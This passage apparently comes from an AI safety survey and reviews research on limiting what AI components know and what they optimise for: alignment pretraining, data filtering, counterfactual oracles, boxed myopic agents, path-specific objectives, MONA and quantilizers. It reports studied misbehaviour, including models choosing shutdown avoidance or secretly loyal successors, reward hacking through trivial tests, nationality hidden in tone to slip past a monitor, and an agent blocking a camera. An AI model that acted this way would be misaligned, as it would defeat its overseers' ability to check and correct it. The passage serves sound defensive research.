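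Models' stated preferences match their choices less well when the choice involves more than naming a favourite. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, asked models to estimate the probability that a patient had a disease, and separately to diagnose the patient or defer the decision. From the two answers they calculated how heavily each model weighed a missed illness against a false alarm. The models' decisions were partly consistent with a single set of weights, but the models were poor at reporting those weights. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) used models' answers to direct questions to predict their choices in the last round of economic games, where there is no future round to plan for. The most consistent difference between the predicted and actual choices was in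 how much money the model's own player received.

### Effects on work that is not about the preference

If a preference functions as a goal, it should affect behaviour even when nobody asks the model to choose. In their donation experiment, Slama and colleagues found that all five models were more likely to refuse to give advice when the question involved entities the models had ranked low, although nobody had instructed them to treat those entities differently.

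The effects on the quality of work were weaker. The researchers asked the models to answer reading-comprehension questions for a user in a competition, with any winnings going to a named entity. Two models were slightly more accurate when the money would go to an entity they preferred, one showed the opposite pattern, and two showed no clear relationship. On tasks that required several steps and tool use, the researchers found no effect in any model.

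Zhou and Ackerman looked for the same effect in essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures, and translations. They told a model that a sponsor would fund an outcome if the model's text won a competition. The outcome came from either the top third or the bottom third of that model's ranking. Other models judged the texts without knowing what the sponsor had promised. Texts written for a preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable benefit.

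The models could have written better texts. When the prompt urged them to make a strong effort, their texts won 76.8% of comparisons with texts written without the plea. But a model can respond to such a plea by following instructions, so this comparison does not show that it believed in the sponsor or could be motivated by a consequence. When a win would fund something harmful, however, the models' texts won only 40.5% of comparisons with texts written for a competition without a sponsor. A consequence can therefore affect how well a model works, at least when training probably taught the model to avoid it. The rankings from forced choices had no comparable effect.

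Wang and colleagues came closer to observing what models do without a task. They told each model that it had free time to do whatever it liked. When asked only to write, the models mostly produced contemplative essays, most often about memory and attention. In other sessions, where the models also had web search and a command line, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to draw mathematical patterns, while GPT 5.4 read astronomy news. More capable models did more in each session. However, sessions lasted at most ten turns, and the models were responding to an invitation. The results show that a model can choose an activity for itself, but these activities are very different from acquiring resources or resisting shutdown.

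### Changing what the training text says about AI

None of these experiments shows where the preferences came from. Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities of different models became more alike with scale, and suggested that training on overlapping text was the cause. To test such an explanation, researchers must change the text and retrain the models. Tice, Radmard and colleagues did this for text about AI in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026).

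The researchers trained four language models with 6.9 billion parameters each on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). One model learned from ordinary web text. For the second, the researchers used lists of blocked terms to remove general discussion of AI and negative portrayals of intelligent non-human characters, such as HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. This removed about 9% of the main training data, which they replaced with more of the remaining text. The other two models learned from the ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, including news articles, research papers and stories. The AI systems in one model's synthetic documents behaved badly in high-stakes situations, while those in the other's behaved well.

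The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 scenarios with two possible actions. The bad action, such as avoiding shutdown or acquiring resources, would help with many different goals. In one scenario, the model is designing its successor and can secretly make it loyal to the model's own values. The synthetic documents covered situations similar to 2,671 of the scenarios. The researchers held back the other 1,503 to see whether any effect carried over to new situations.

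| Text about AI in the training data | Bad action chosen, situations covered by the documents | Bad action chosen, held-back questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of bad behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of good behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

The differences between the models are good evidence that text about AI affects how a model answers when it is told to be an AI assistant. The absolute figures are harder to interpret. A model that chose at random would pick the bad action 50% of the time, so the 45% rate for ordinary text does not show a leaning toward bad behaviour. The evidence that bad examples do harm is mixed. Removing text about AI reduced the rate on both sets of questions, but adding more stories of bad behaviour had no effect on the held-back questions. Adding good examples reduced the rate much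 more than removing text did, and this benefit carried over to the held-back questions.

Much of the benefit survived later training. Tice and colleagues trained all four models on the same 2.15 million example conversations, then on pairs of better and worse responses. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model that had read about well-behaved AI chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The model that had read extra stories of bad behaviour now also did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that familiarity with bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to remove. Adding the good examples only in the last 1% of the initial training worked nearly as well, so developers might not need to include them from the beginning. The additions lowered average scores on tests of general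 ability by two to four percentage points.

The experiment suggests that a model can learn from text what an AI system is expected to do, and then answer accordingly. This is a more specific claim than the argument that broad knowledge leads to broad goals. The experiment measured only which of two written actions a model chose. The researchers trained each version once, and their later training did not include the reinforcement learning on long tasks that developers now use. They used small models so that they could train several, but these models are too weak for the tests with tools that could show whether the added text also changes what a model does unprompted.

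## Limiting what a component knows

Tice and colleagues changed what their models read about AI and measured how the models answered. Developers could go further and keep a whole subject out of a component's training, so that the component cannot represent it. AlphaZero has no goals about its power supply because nothing in its input represents one. Several researchers have proposed keeping far more capable systems ignorant in the same way.

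The principle behind these proposals, as Drexler states it, is that information absent from everything a system receives, both in training and in use, will also be absent from its internal state and output. A component therefore cannot pass such information to other components, whatever code it uses to communicate with them. Developers can rely on this without understanding how a neural network works inside, as long as they know what went into it.

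Information theory has a formal version, the data processing inequality. Let *X* be the facts about some subject, *Y* everything the component receives, and *Z* its output. If *X* can affect *Z* only through *Y*, then:

*I*(*X*; *Z*) ≤ *I*(*X*; *Y*)

Here *I* is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. If the inputs reveal nothing about the subject, the output can't reveal anything about it either.

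In practice, the inputs usually reveal something, and a capable system may draw conclusions from them that its developers did not foresee. Drexler accepts that inference blurs the boundary of what a system knows, but he says it does so only within limits, since nobody could infer a Wikipedia article from knowledge of physics without any knowledge of language. The limits are much harder to find for a system that reads ordinary documents, because almost any document contains clues about the people who wrote it.

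### Separating the ability to learn from knowledge

Drexler (2015), in *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, considers a situation in which developers have opaque AI systems that can build more capable ones, and strong commercial reasons to use them, but no full solution to the problem of controlling superintelligent agents. He suggests having one of these opaque systems build the smallest system that can still learn well.

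The measure of size comes from minimum description length (MDL), a principle for choosing between explanations of data. It favours the hypothesis *H* that gives the shortest total description of the data *D*, counting both the hypothesis and whatever it leaves unexplained:

minimise *L*(*H*) + *L*(*D* | *H*)

A million alternating zeros and ones take a million digits to write out, but a one-line rule describes them all. Drexler applies this idea of description length to the learning system itself. Developers would teach each candidate system a range of subjects, test it, and keep the system with the shortest description among those that score adequately.

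This should remove most knowledge, because it takes up a lot of space and is easy to teach again. Infants can learn a language without starting with any of its words. A system without a vocabulary could not guess one, because it would have no basis for choosing English over Chinese or Klingon. The same goes for most of biology and history, which depend on how things happened to turn out. Something like mathematics and logic would remain. Specific plans for acting in the world would also be removed, because they contain a lot of detail that does not help with learning in general.

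The next step is what Drexler calls knowledge metering, in which developers would teach each copy of the empty learner only what it needs for one speciality, and record what they taught. A specialist in designing hypersonic aircraft would study structures, heat and airflow, but not language or politics. A second round of distillation could remove whatever the specialist does not use, including its ability to learn. Developers could also start every task from the same saved state, so that nothing learned in one task carries over to the next.

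The plan depends on an opaque and possibly untrustworthy system to do the distilling. Drexler assumes that the ability to improve AI systems will appear before dangerous agency does, or that developers can return to an earlier saved version and make it appear first. He also leaves open how to measure description length. He suggests that a description might refer to ready-made algorithms in a library, but if the library contained a trained language model, a very short description could bring in everything that model had learned.

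In 2015 Drexler pointed out that machine learning already separated learning from knowledge, since a short specification and a large dataset produced the trained system. Large language models have blurred that separation, because much of their ability to pick up a new task from a few examples comes from the same training on text that supplies their knowledge. Distillation would have to preserve the ability while discarding the knowledge, and the only method Drexler offers is to have a capable AI system work on it.

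### Science without people

A simpler way to produce an ignorant system is to choose its training data carefully from the start. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes a design called STEM AI, in which developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. They would also use transparency tools, which examine a network's internal workings, to check that the model does not consider anything outside these fields. A model that knows little about people should be much worse at deceiving them.

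Hubinger takes this argument from Ramana Kumar, then at DeepMind, and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant imagine an advanced system that designs a city's transport network. Its developers test it on invented cities, and the designs look good and come with convincing arguments. If the system has no model of people, its designs probably look good because they are good. If it can predict what people will approve of, it may instead have found designs that merely look good, and the developers would be checking them with the same judgment the system had learned to satisfy.

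Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to an exam, where a score is good evidence of knowledge if the student studied the subject, but weaker evidence if the student practised on past papers. In information theory terms, a model of people raises the mutual information between the system's output and the human judgement meant to check it. Leaving out the model of people does not solve the problem completely, because developers who reject bad-looking designs and rebuild the system will still gradually favour versions that fool them. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this pressure to be weaker because it operates less often.

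Kumar and Garrabrant also worry about programming errors. If one makes a system pursue the opposite of its intended objective, the result could be far worse when that objective refers to what people want than when it refers to solving puzzles. A system that can predict people's reactions accurately also needs little more to manipulate them. They add that a detailed enough simulation of a person might itself be able to suffer, and that predicting agents could slightly raise the risk of a system developing agent-like parts.

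It is hard to find useful work for a system that does not model people. A transport network is for people, so it is hard to specify a good one without describing what passengers need. Even abstract puzzles carry some information about whoever designed them. People also leave out things they care about when they write down an objective, and such a system cannot fill the gaps. Avoiding models of people also conflicts with oversight, because a system trained to satisfy people who inspect its reasoning will learn something about those people. Kumar and Garrabrant do not consider their case decisive. They conclude that developers should decide early whether a system will model people, and then either do it very well or not at all.

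One of Hubinger's objections to STEM AI is that a model confined to science could build other models that consider things outside it. For example, a system that designs learning programs might never represent a person, but one of its programs could learn about people once someone ran it on other data. Drexler's principle gives some protection only while the new program stays inside the sealed system, where it receives no more information than the system that made it. Hubinger suggests that developers could try to prevent the model from containing any process that searches for ways to achieve an objective, or could ensure that every such process is myopic. He hopes that the absence of models of humans would make either condition easier to enforce.

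Hubinger also objects that STEM AI could not help researchers align other AI systems with human intentions, because its safety comes from not representing humans. It could bring enormous benefits by solving problems such as protein folding, but it might also speed up the technology for building advanced AI without making that AI any safer. He suggests directing it toward technologies that might help with alignment indirectly, such as emulating a human brain in software, but doubts whether this would work.

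In 2022, Yudkowsky proposed more detailed restrictions in a list of principles for a powerful system with a limited task. Behaviourism means that the system should not model other minds in accurate detail. This goes further than Kumar and Garrabrant's proposal because it includes other AI systems. Domaining means that the system should work out only what its task requires, and should ideally reason about separate subjects separately. For example, it should not reason about its operators while it designs a machine part. Domaining would restrict even a system with broad knowledge, but developers would need a way to enforce it inside the system. Whitelisting means specifying what to allow instead of what to forbid. STEM AI's training data and the list of grids that AlphaZero receives are both whitelists.

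### A model with no concept of itself

Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, has proposed withholding only a system's knowledge of itself. *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* describes an oracle, a system that only answers questions, with no concept of "me". It could still learn about the whole world, perhaps from all the data on the internet. It might read in the news that an AI project is using a certain supercomputer in Mexico, but even if it were running on that computer, it would not conclude that it was the project.

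Such a system would not treat a question as addressed to it, so its operators would have to use its predictions indirectly. To look for a cancer treatment, they could have ordinary software search its world model for the most likely story in which someone discovers a cure within ten years, then try that story's treatment. The story might leave out a disastrous side effect, but the operators could ask follow-up questions, and Byrnes expects the answers to be honest even when they are wrong. In his view, a system cannot try to preserve itself or manipulate anyone if it does not know that it is a computation running in the physical world.

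Byrnes presented this as brainstorming and later withdrew some of his claims. He had first written that any fixed computation from input to output would be self-unaware, as would an idealised program that finds the best predictor of the internet. A reader objected that a system predicting the world will often do better if it knows that it affects the world, so training may produce that knowledge without anyone intending it. The reader agreed that a self-unaware oracle would probably be safe, but argued that nobody knows how to build one or how to tell in advance whether a system will be self-unaware. Another commenter pointed to evolution, which has no self-awareness but has produced ever more of the living things it operates on.

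One of Byrnes's examples was a future descendant of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. GPT-4 is such a descendant, and it showed considerable knowledge of itself in the tests by Ngo and colleagues. This shows that a language model can have self-knowledge if its developers don't take steps to exclude it. However, GPT-4 is not a clean test of the proposal, because OpenAI trained it on human feedback as well as on prediction and may have given it facts about itself.

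### Filtering the training data

None of these designs has been built as described, but researchers have tested a more modest version by removing one subject from a language model's training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, aiming to keep them from learning specialised biology that might help someone make a weapon. They tested for this knowledge with questions about related but less dangerous facts.

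The strictest filter discarded every document that contained at least two entries from a list of technical terms. This removed 8.42% of the documents in the main training data and 9.36% in the final stage. A less strict version used a small neural network to check the flagged documents from the final stage and restore the harmless ones, which roughly halved the number removed there. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

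On the standard multiple-choice test of this knowledge, always picking the longest of the four answers scores 46%, so the researchers excluded questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. They also had the filtered models rate each answer separately, without seeing the alternatives, and the models did no better than chance. Filtering also lowered scores on ordinary multiple-choice questions, but slightly less than circuit breaking, a method that disrupts a trained model's internal processing of a subject. The researchers found no overall loss of ability outside biology.

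Filtering withstood attempts to restore the knowledge by further training much better than circuit breaking did. The filtered models substantially resisted relearning through 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens of text about the missing subject, more than ten times what earlier defences had withstood. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text was enough to undo circuit breaking quickly, but it did not affect the filtered models. This suggests that the filtered models lacked the knowledge, whereas circuit breaking had mostly made it harder to reach.

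O'Brien and colleagues point out that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms, and that anyone who can run a hundred could run more. Suitable text may be harder to obtain than computing power. They also tried to strengthen the effect by adding deliberately false biology to the training data, but this often made the filtered models score higher, perhaps because it taught them to exploit patterns in the test.

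Filtering by document can miss forbidden material because a useful document may contain a few sentences on the forbidden subject. GPT-2 learned some basic French from English documents containing short French phrases. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) therefore filtered individual tokens. They tried to remove medical knowledge from models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters while preserving knowledge of biology. In one version, they left medical tokens in the text but did not train the model to predict them. In another, they also replaced each medical token with a placeholder.

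With the placeholder method, the largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. For filtering by document, the figure was about 1/30. The filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams but were not noticeably worse at biology or other subjects. Filtered models still improved at medicine as they got larger, but much more slowly than unfiltered models did, so the gap between them grew.

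Rathi and Radford found that models trained with token filtering learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered model did. Some researchers had worried that a model must understand a subject to recognise and refuse requests about it. Rathi and Radford's models were small, however, and they chose medicine because they could not afford to train models large enough to have dangerous abilities.

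### When the missing information arrives later

But filtering failed when the models were given the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about the excluded subject and supplied each with a scientific abstract that contained the answer. The filtered models did well because they could still read and reason. Circuit breaking impaired the model's use of such text, but no combination of defences withstood further training together with supplied information. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of AI safety methods, also notes that a model can acquire excluded abilities through online search, which limits what any restriction on training can guarantee.

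We should expect this failure under Drexler's principle, which requires the information to be absent in use as well as in training. A component that can search the web can still look up a subject that its developers filtered out of the training data. The same component might be quite safe if it received only a list of measurements.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could keep sensitive knowledge in a separate database and connect the model to it only for trusted users. Drexler had proposed something similar for components in general. If developers train a system with access to an efficient outside resource and reward it for economy, he argued, it should not develop an equivalent ability of its own. The developers can then see when the system uses the resource and cut off access if necessary.

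### From one subject to the world at large

These experiments show that a language model can be ignorant of a specialised subject and still be useful. It would be much harder to keep one from learning about people, money or computers. A list of technical terms is enough to find most of the text about a branch of biology, and removing that text discards less than a tenth of the documents. Almost everything people write contains evidence of what people want and how they behave, so a filter that removed all of it would leave little to train on. A model could also learn a great deal about deception from novels and news reports even if every document that mentioned the word were removed, whereas it could not deduce an obscure laboratory result from them.

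Current practice is also less ambitious than the experiments. The developers of Beam, a recent language model, removed duplicates, unnecessary personal data and sexual material from its training data, but left filters for specific harms until later (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026).

The experiments tested models' knowledge, not their goals. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works well for precise facts, which come from a small share of documents, but poorly for general tendencies. They cite studies in which removing toxic text sometimes made models easier to provoke into harmful answers. Tice and colleagues' results complicate this distinction, because removing text about AI changed which actions their model chose.

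A whitelist avoids many of these problems in domains that supply their own data, such as chess and formal mathematics. Kumar and Garrabrant suggest that a system trained in a computer-generated virtual world would be much less likely to learn about people than one trained on human text and video. Developers who need a component to read ordinary language usually cannot use a whitelist. Drexler's ideal translator, for example, has to know about nearly everything people discuss, so its developers must keep it within its task by some means other than limiting what it knows.

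## Limiting a component's objective and time horizon

Developers can keep Drexler's translator within its task by scoring each sentence separately, regardless of what readers do afterwards. Many other components learn from results that their own output influences. A news recommender, for example, scores better when it predicts clicks more accurately. It can do this by learning users' tastes or by showing them articles that make their tastes more predictable. Training that compares results over a long enough period will reward both methods.

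In reinforcement learning, the discount factor *γ*, a number from 0 to 1, determines how much later rewards count. Training multiplies a reward one step ahead by *γ*, a reward two steps ahead by *γ*², and so on. Suppose that action A earns 1.0 now and 1.0 at the next step. Action B earns only 0.6 now, but it alters the later feedback so that the next step earns 3.0. The totals are:

A: 1.0 + 1.0*γ*

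B: 0.6 + 3.0*γ*

With a discount factor of 0.9, A totals 1.9 and B totals 3.3, so training favours B. With a discount factor of 0, the totals are 1.0 and 0.6, so training favours A. At 0.2, both actions total 1.2. A discount factor of 0.1 is low enough for training to favour A with these numbers, but training would favour B if B could raise the next reward to 10. Only a discount factor of 0 ensures that training favours A however large B's later reward is.

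### Tests of myopic training

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested whether myopic training has this effect. They built two problems so simple that a learner would almost certainly exploit its influence on later data if training rewarded that.

In one problem, the learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best guess for each is zero. But if it guesses more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying at the next step and becomes easy to predict. That guess adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error now but reduces the error later.

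The other problem is a prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays each round against its own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more in the present round and lowers the next round's reward by 1, so cooperation gives a higher discounted return only if the discount factor is above 0.5. Krueger and colleagues set it to 0, so a myopic agent should defect. Frequent cooperation is a sign that later rewards have influenced the agent's training.

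Learners trained with ordinary methods passed both tests. But they often failed when the researchers added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. The rewards and the discount factor did not change. Copying successful learners favoured those that had improved their own later conditions, even though each learner's own training was myopic. Failures were more common with larger populations and more frequent copying.

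Q-learning, a standard method, also failed in three of five runs of the dilemma without any outer process, with agents cooperating 80–90% of the time in those runs. Q-learning estimates the average reward that follows each action. If the previous move were random, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −0.5. But an agent tends to repeat its moves, so it mostly defects after defecting, which earns −0.5, or cooperates after cooperating, which earns 0. This can make cooperation look about as good as defection, even though the method gives later rewards no weight.

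Krueger and colleagues tried to solve the problem by moving the learners between copies of the environment, so that each learner's influence would mostly benefit another learner. This worked well in the two tests but not in a simulated news service, where users became more interested in whatever the recommender showed them. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt later reran the simulation in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022). Swapping environments slowed the drift in users' interests at first but increased it in the end, because it also made the recommenders more accurate. Farquhar and colleagues also point out that each learner eventually returns to the same environment, so swapping weakens the incentive but doesn't remove it.

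These experiments used tiny learners, so they are weak evidence of how often the problem occurs in large models. But they show that a component's time horizon depends on the whole process that produces it. A company might train a recommender on single clicks, then keep whichever version retains the most users over a month. That selection is an outer process much like the one in the experiments, and it rewards effects that take a month to appear.

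### Scoring answers that nobody reads

If a prediction can change the outcome it describes, developers can score only the predictions that nobody sees. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, call a system trained this way a counterfactual oracle. Operators ask it about some measurable quantity *F*, such as a company's share price in three months, and it produces an answer *o*. Usually, they shut the oracle down with a reward of zero and then read the answer. Occasionally, a random "erasure" hides the answer from everyone, and an automatic system waits for the outcome and scores the prediction. The reward is:

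*R* = *I* × *S*(*F*, *o*)

*I* is 1 if there is an erasure and 0 otherwise. *S* is a proper scoring rule, which means that its expected value is highest when the answer equals the expected outcome. One example is the negative squared error, −(*F* − *o*)². The oracle therefore maximises its expected reward with the answer:

*o* = E[*F* | erasure]

This is the expected value of *F* if nobody reads the answer. An unread answer can't affect the outcome, so the oracle gains nothing by choosing an answer that would manipulate its readers.

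Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 imaginary companies. The network was a counterfactual oracle, meaning that it was trained only on predictions that stayed hidden. Each company earned a fixed profit if the prediction was hidden, or 70% of that profit plus 60% of the predicted figure if it was public. A company with a fixed profit of 6 therefore earned 7.8 if the oracle publicly predicted 6. A forecaster trained on public results could be exactly right by predicting 10.5, since 70% of 6 plus 60% of 10.5 is 10.5. The oracle instead learned to predict 6. Its error on hidden predictions fell to zero, but its public predictions remained wrong because they changed the profits.

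Researchers can check such a design with a causal influence diagram, which has an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly affects. In a diagram with one decision, an agent can have an incentive to control a variable only if a chain of arrows runs from its action, through that variable, to its reward. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) applies this test to the counterfactual oracle. No such chain passes through the actual world, because the reward comes entirely from the imagined world in which nobody reads the answer.

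The oracle's public errors are useful in warnings, which should describe what will happen if nobody acts on them, but they are a drawback when people want to know what will happen after they hear the forecast. The design also works only for questions that a machine can score without human help, and the scoring system must be safe from manipulation. If operators ask whether a medical treatment will work, someone must test the treatment after an erasure, even though nobody has read the oracle's answer. Operators also must not put the same question to a second oracle after an erasure, because the first oracle's best answer would then account for people reading the second one's.

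Learning can also be slow, because the oracle gets useful feedback only when an answer is erased. If 1% of answers are erased, it learns nothing from the rest. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which erasures happen only in the world model the oracle uses for planning.

### An unambitious agent in a sealed room

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, apply a limited horizon to an agent that could in principle learn any task. They call the design Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence, or BoMAI. The agent runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It displays text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives rewards between 0 and 1. Opening the door ends the episode, and the agent receives zero for any remaining steps. At step *j* of an episode with *m* steps, it maximises:

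*V* = E[*rⱼ* + *rⱼ₊₁* + … + *rₘ*]

The agent can plan many steps ahead within the episode, unlike an agent with a discount factor of 0. But it can affect the outside world only through what the operator does after leaving, and by then it has received all the rewards that count. Power over the outside world therefore can't increase those rewards.

This argument assumes that the agent understands its situation correctly. Two hypotheses could fit everything it has observed: that its reward is the number the operator types, or that its reward is whatever number the computer's memory holds. Under the memory hypothesis, the agent might expect to gain by tricking the operator into starting some process outside that later alters the memory. Cohen and colleagues therefore give the agent a prior (its starting probabilities for different world models) that favours models needing little memory to predict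 events within an episode:

*w* ∝ *β*^*ℓ*

Here *ℓ* is the number of memory cells a model can use during an episode, and *β* is a number between 0 and 1. If *β* is 0.5, ten extra cells reduce a model's starting weight by a factor of 1,024. A model that tracks the outside world during an episode should need more memory than one that holds it fixed until the door opens.

The resulting theorem concerns "benign" world models, in which an episode's rewards do not depend on the outside effects of that episode's actions. As *β* approaches 0, the probability that the agent eventually plans only with benign models approaches 1. Cohen and colleagues also prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor who sometimes chooses its actions, and that it needs the mentor less and less.

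The theorem's assumptions are demanding. The agent's set of possible models must include a true description of the world, and any sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign must use more memory than the true one. The room must also let nothing out, and nobody may tamper with the computer. As evidence that larger systems take more memory to model, Cohen and colleagues report that among the better programs on a public leaderboard of reinforcement-learning tasks, those for larger environments used more memory. This finding is only loosely related to the theorem's assumption about memory.

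Even then, nobody could run the algorithm, because it would have to simulate the entire world alongside many alternatives. The guarantee also applies only in the long run. Cohen and colleagues expect the agent to learn early that rewards stop when the door opens, but they have no proof that it will be safe before then.

A sealed room also does not ensure correct answers. The operator can reward only answers that seem correct, so the agent may learn to be convincing rather than correct. It might threaten to cause harm outside the room unless it gets a high reward. Cohen and colleagues doubt that such a threat would be credible, because the operator could prevent the harm by doing nothing after leaving. That is reassuring only if the operator recognises which actions would carry out the threat.

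### Path-specific objectives

A recommender can't do its job in isolation from people, because its output has to reach them. Farquhar and colleagues instead remove the reward for one kind of influence, without changing the time horizon. They call part of an environment "delicate" if it is hard to specify a good reward for it and deliberately influencing it could easily do harm. People's political beliefs may be an example.

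Let *U* be the total reward, *a* the action the agent is considering, and *Z*(*a*) the way the delicate part would develop after that action. Ordinary training and path-specific training then maximise different quantities:

ordinary: *U*(*a*, *Z*(*a*))

path-specific: *U*(*a*, *Z*(*ā*))

The path-specific objective calculates the reward as if the delicate part of the state, *Z*, had developed as it would after a default action, *ā*. The agent can still plan many steps ahead, but it gets no reward from its own effects on *Z*.

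Farquhar and colleagues give the example of an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns a reward of 1. The short path would earn 10, but a person is blocking it. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river, which earns nothing in itself but clears the short path, and collects 10. If the designers treat the person's position as delicate, they calculate the training rewards as though the person were still on the path. Pushing then has no benefit, so the agent goes the long way. If the person has already fallen in for some other reason, the agent takes the short path.

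Training requires an estimate of how the delicate part would have developed after the default action, which nobody can observe. Beyond a single time step, developers can't get this estimate from experiments alone, so they need a simulation or further assumptions. Farquhar and colleagues suggest simulating a policy the developers trust, assuming a simple rule for how the delicate part normally changes, or holding it at its present value. A crude estimate still removes the incentive, as long as it doesn't depend on the agent's action.

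In the simulated news service, all three approaches reduced the drift in users' interests without much loss of accuracy. Some drift remained because an accurate recommender shows people what they already like, which made the simulated users like it more. Even random recommendations caused some drift. The method therefore protects people only if harmful changes are unlikely as side effects, and Farquhar and colleagues know of no general way to prove that they are.

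The developers must also decide in advance which things are delicate, meaning that the component should have no incentive to change them. If they include people's political beliefs but not their sleep, a recommender's objective could still reward keeping people awake at night.

### Approval from an overseer

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, return to training on one step at a time. A component trained only on the immediate reward has no incentive to do preparatory work, such as writing good tests before writing a program. MONA, which stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, gets around this with an overseer, who may be a person or another model. The overseer estimates how useful each action will be later, and training maximises the sum of the immediate reward and this approval:

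*r* = *rᴵ* + *rᴬ*

In the example with actions A and B, suppose the overseer sees no legitimate benefit in B's effect on later feedback and forecasts a value of 1.0 for the next step after either action. A then scores 2.0 and B scores 1.6, so training favours A. If the developers replaced the forecast with the reward actually observed at the next step, the scores would be 2.0 and 3.6, and training would favour B again. Training would also favour B if B misled the overseer into forecasting more than 1.4 for the step after it.

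More generally, a theorem about the causal diagram shows that ordinary reinforcement learning gives an agent an incentive to control every later state and reward in the episode, whereas MONA gives it an incentive to control only the present state, the present reward and the overseer's approval.

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA on multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in an unwanted way by combining two or more steps, none of which would be enough alone. They used three environments. Two were two-step environments that used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model now several generations old.

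In the coding environment, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to solve it. Another model scored the tests for correctness but not for how well they covered the problem, and the program's score depended on how many of the tests it passed. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as tests that all had the same answer, and then programs that passed them without solving the problem. Across ten runs, these models scored highly in training but badly on tests they had not written. The models trained with MONA scored lower in training but better on those tests, although both methods used the same rewards.

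In the loan environment, the model first rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality, then used only the rewritten text to accept or reject it. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers constructed the data so that the correct decision always matched the applicant's nationality but matched their cash flow only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey the nationality through its tone. It described the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and scored higher than should have been possible without knowing the nationality. Changing only the nationality greatly reduced this model's accuracy but made little difference to the model trained with MONA, which scored about as well as possible without the forbidden information. The monitor's average penalty was below 0.002 out of 1 for both methods,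 so it could not be used to distinguish them. These results come from five runs of each method.

The monitor may not have caused the concealment. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, but it still learned to hide it during ordinary training. They think the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before this training.

The third environment was a small grid in which an agent could push two blocks into a hole for a reward of 1 each, with a penalty of 0.01 per step. A camera ended the game when it detected a block going in, so the agent was supposed to score only once. Agents trained over longer horizons used one block to obstruct the camera and then scored twice, but the agent trained with MONA did not. When the overseer's forecasts were less accurate, the agent needed a longer horizon to complete the task, but even with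 large errors there was a horizon at which it performed well without blocking the camera.

Results like these require that the outcomes of the agent's actions not affect the approval it receives. In a variant of the loan task, the researchers had a fixed copy of the model make the loan decision, and used the result to score the rewritten application. The agent soon learned to influence the copy through the tone of the application, and nationality affected the decisions again. Using better forecasters to guide approval carries a similar risk. Traders in a prediction market might notice the hidden nationality, correctly predict a high score, and so lead the overseer to approve the trick.

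MONA also cannot prevent reward hacking within a single step. In the coding environment, for example, a program could recognise each test input and return a stored answer. Developers must therefore make each step small enough for the overseer to judge, which becomes harder as components become able to do more in a single step.

### Bounded tasks and adequate solutions

A short horizon does not limit how much effort a component devotes to its present task. Yudkowsky's 2022 list of principles for a limited system includes one that does, called taskishness. It requires the task to be bounded in space, in time, and in the knowledge and effort needed to complete it. In Yudkowsky's example, an enchanted broom told to fill a cauldron should also be told how long the cauldron has to stay full, and that a 99.9% chance of its being full is as good as a 99.99% chance. Otherwise, the broom has a reason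 to keep adding water.

Mild optimisation means the system looks for an adequate solution and stops when it finds one. Yudkowsky worries that a very hard search tends to find extreme solutions, which are more likely to break something that nobody thought to protect.

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer of 2015, which Farquhar and colleagues mention as related work, is a formal version of this idea. It starts from a distribution of actions that developers consider reasonably safe, such as the things people normally do. It ranks the actions by expected reward and picks one at random from the best fraction *q*. No action becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was before, so for any measure of harm *c* that is never negative:

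E[*c* | quantilizer] ≤ E[*c* | original distribution] / *q*

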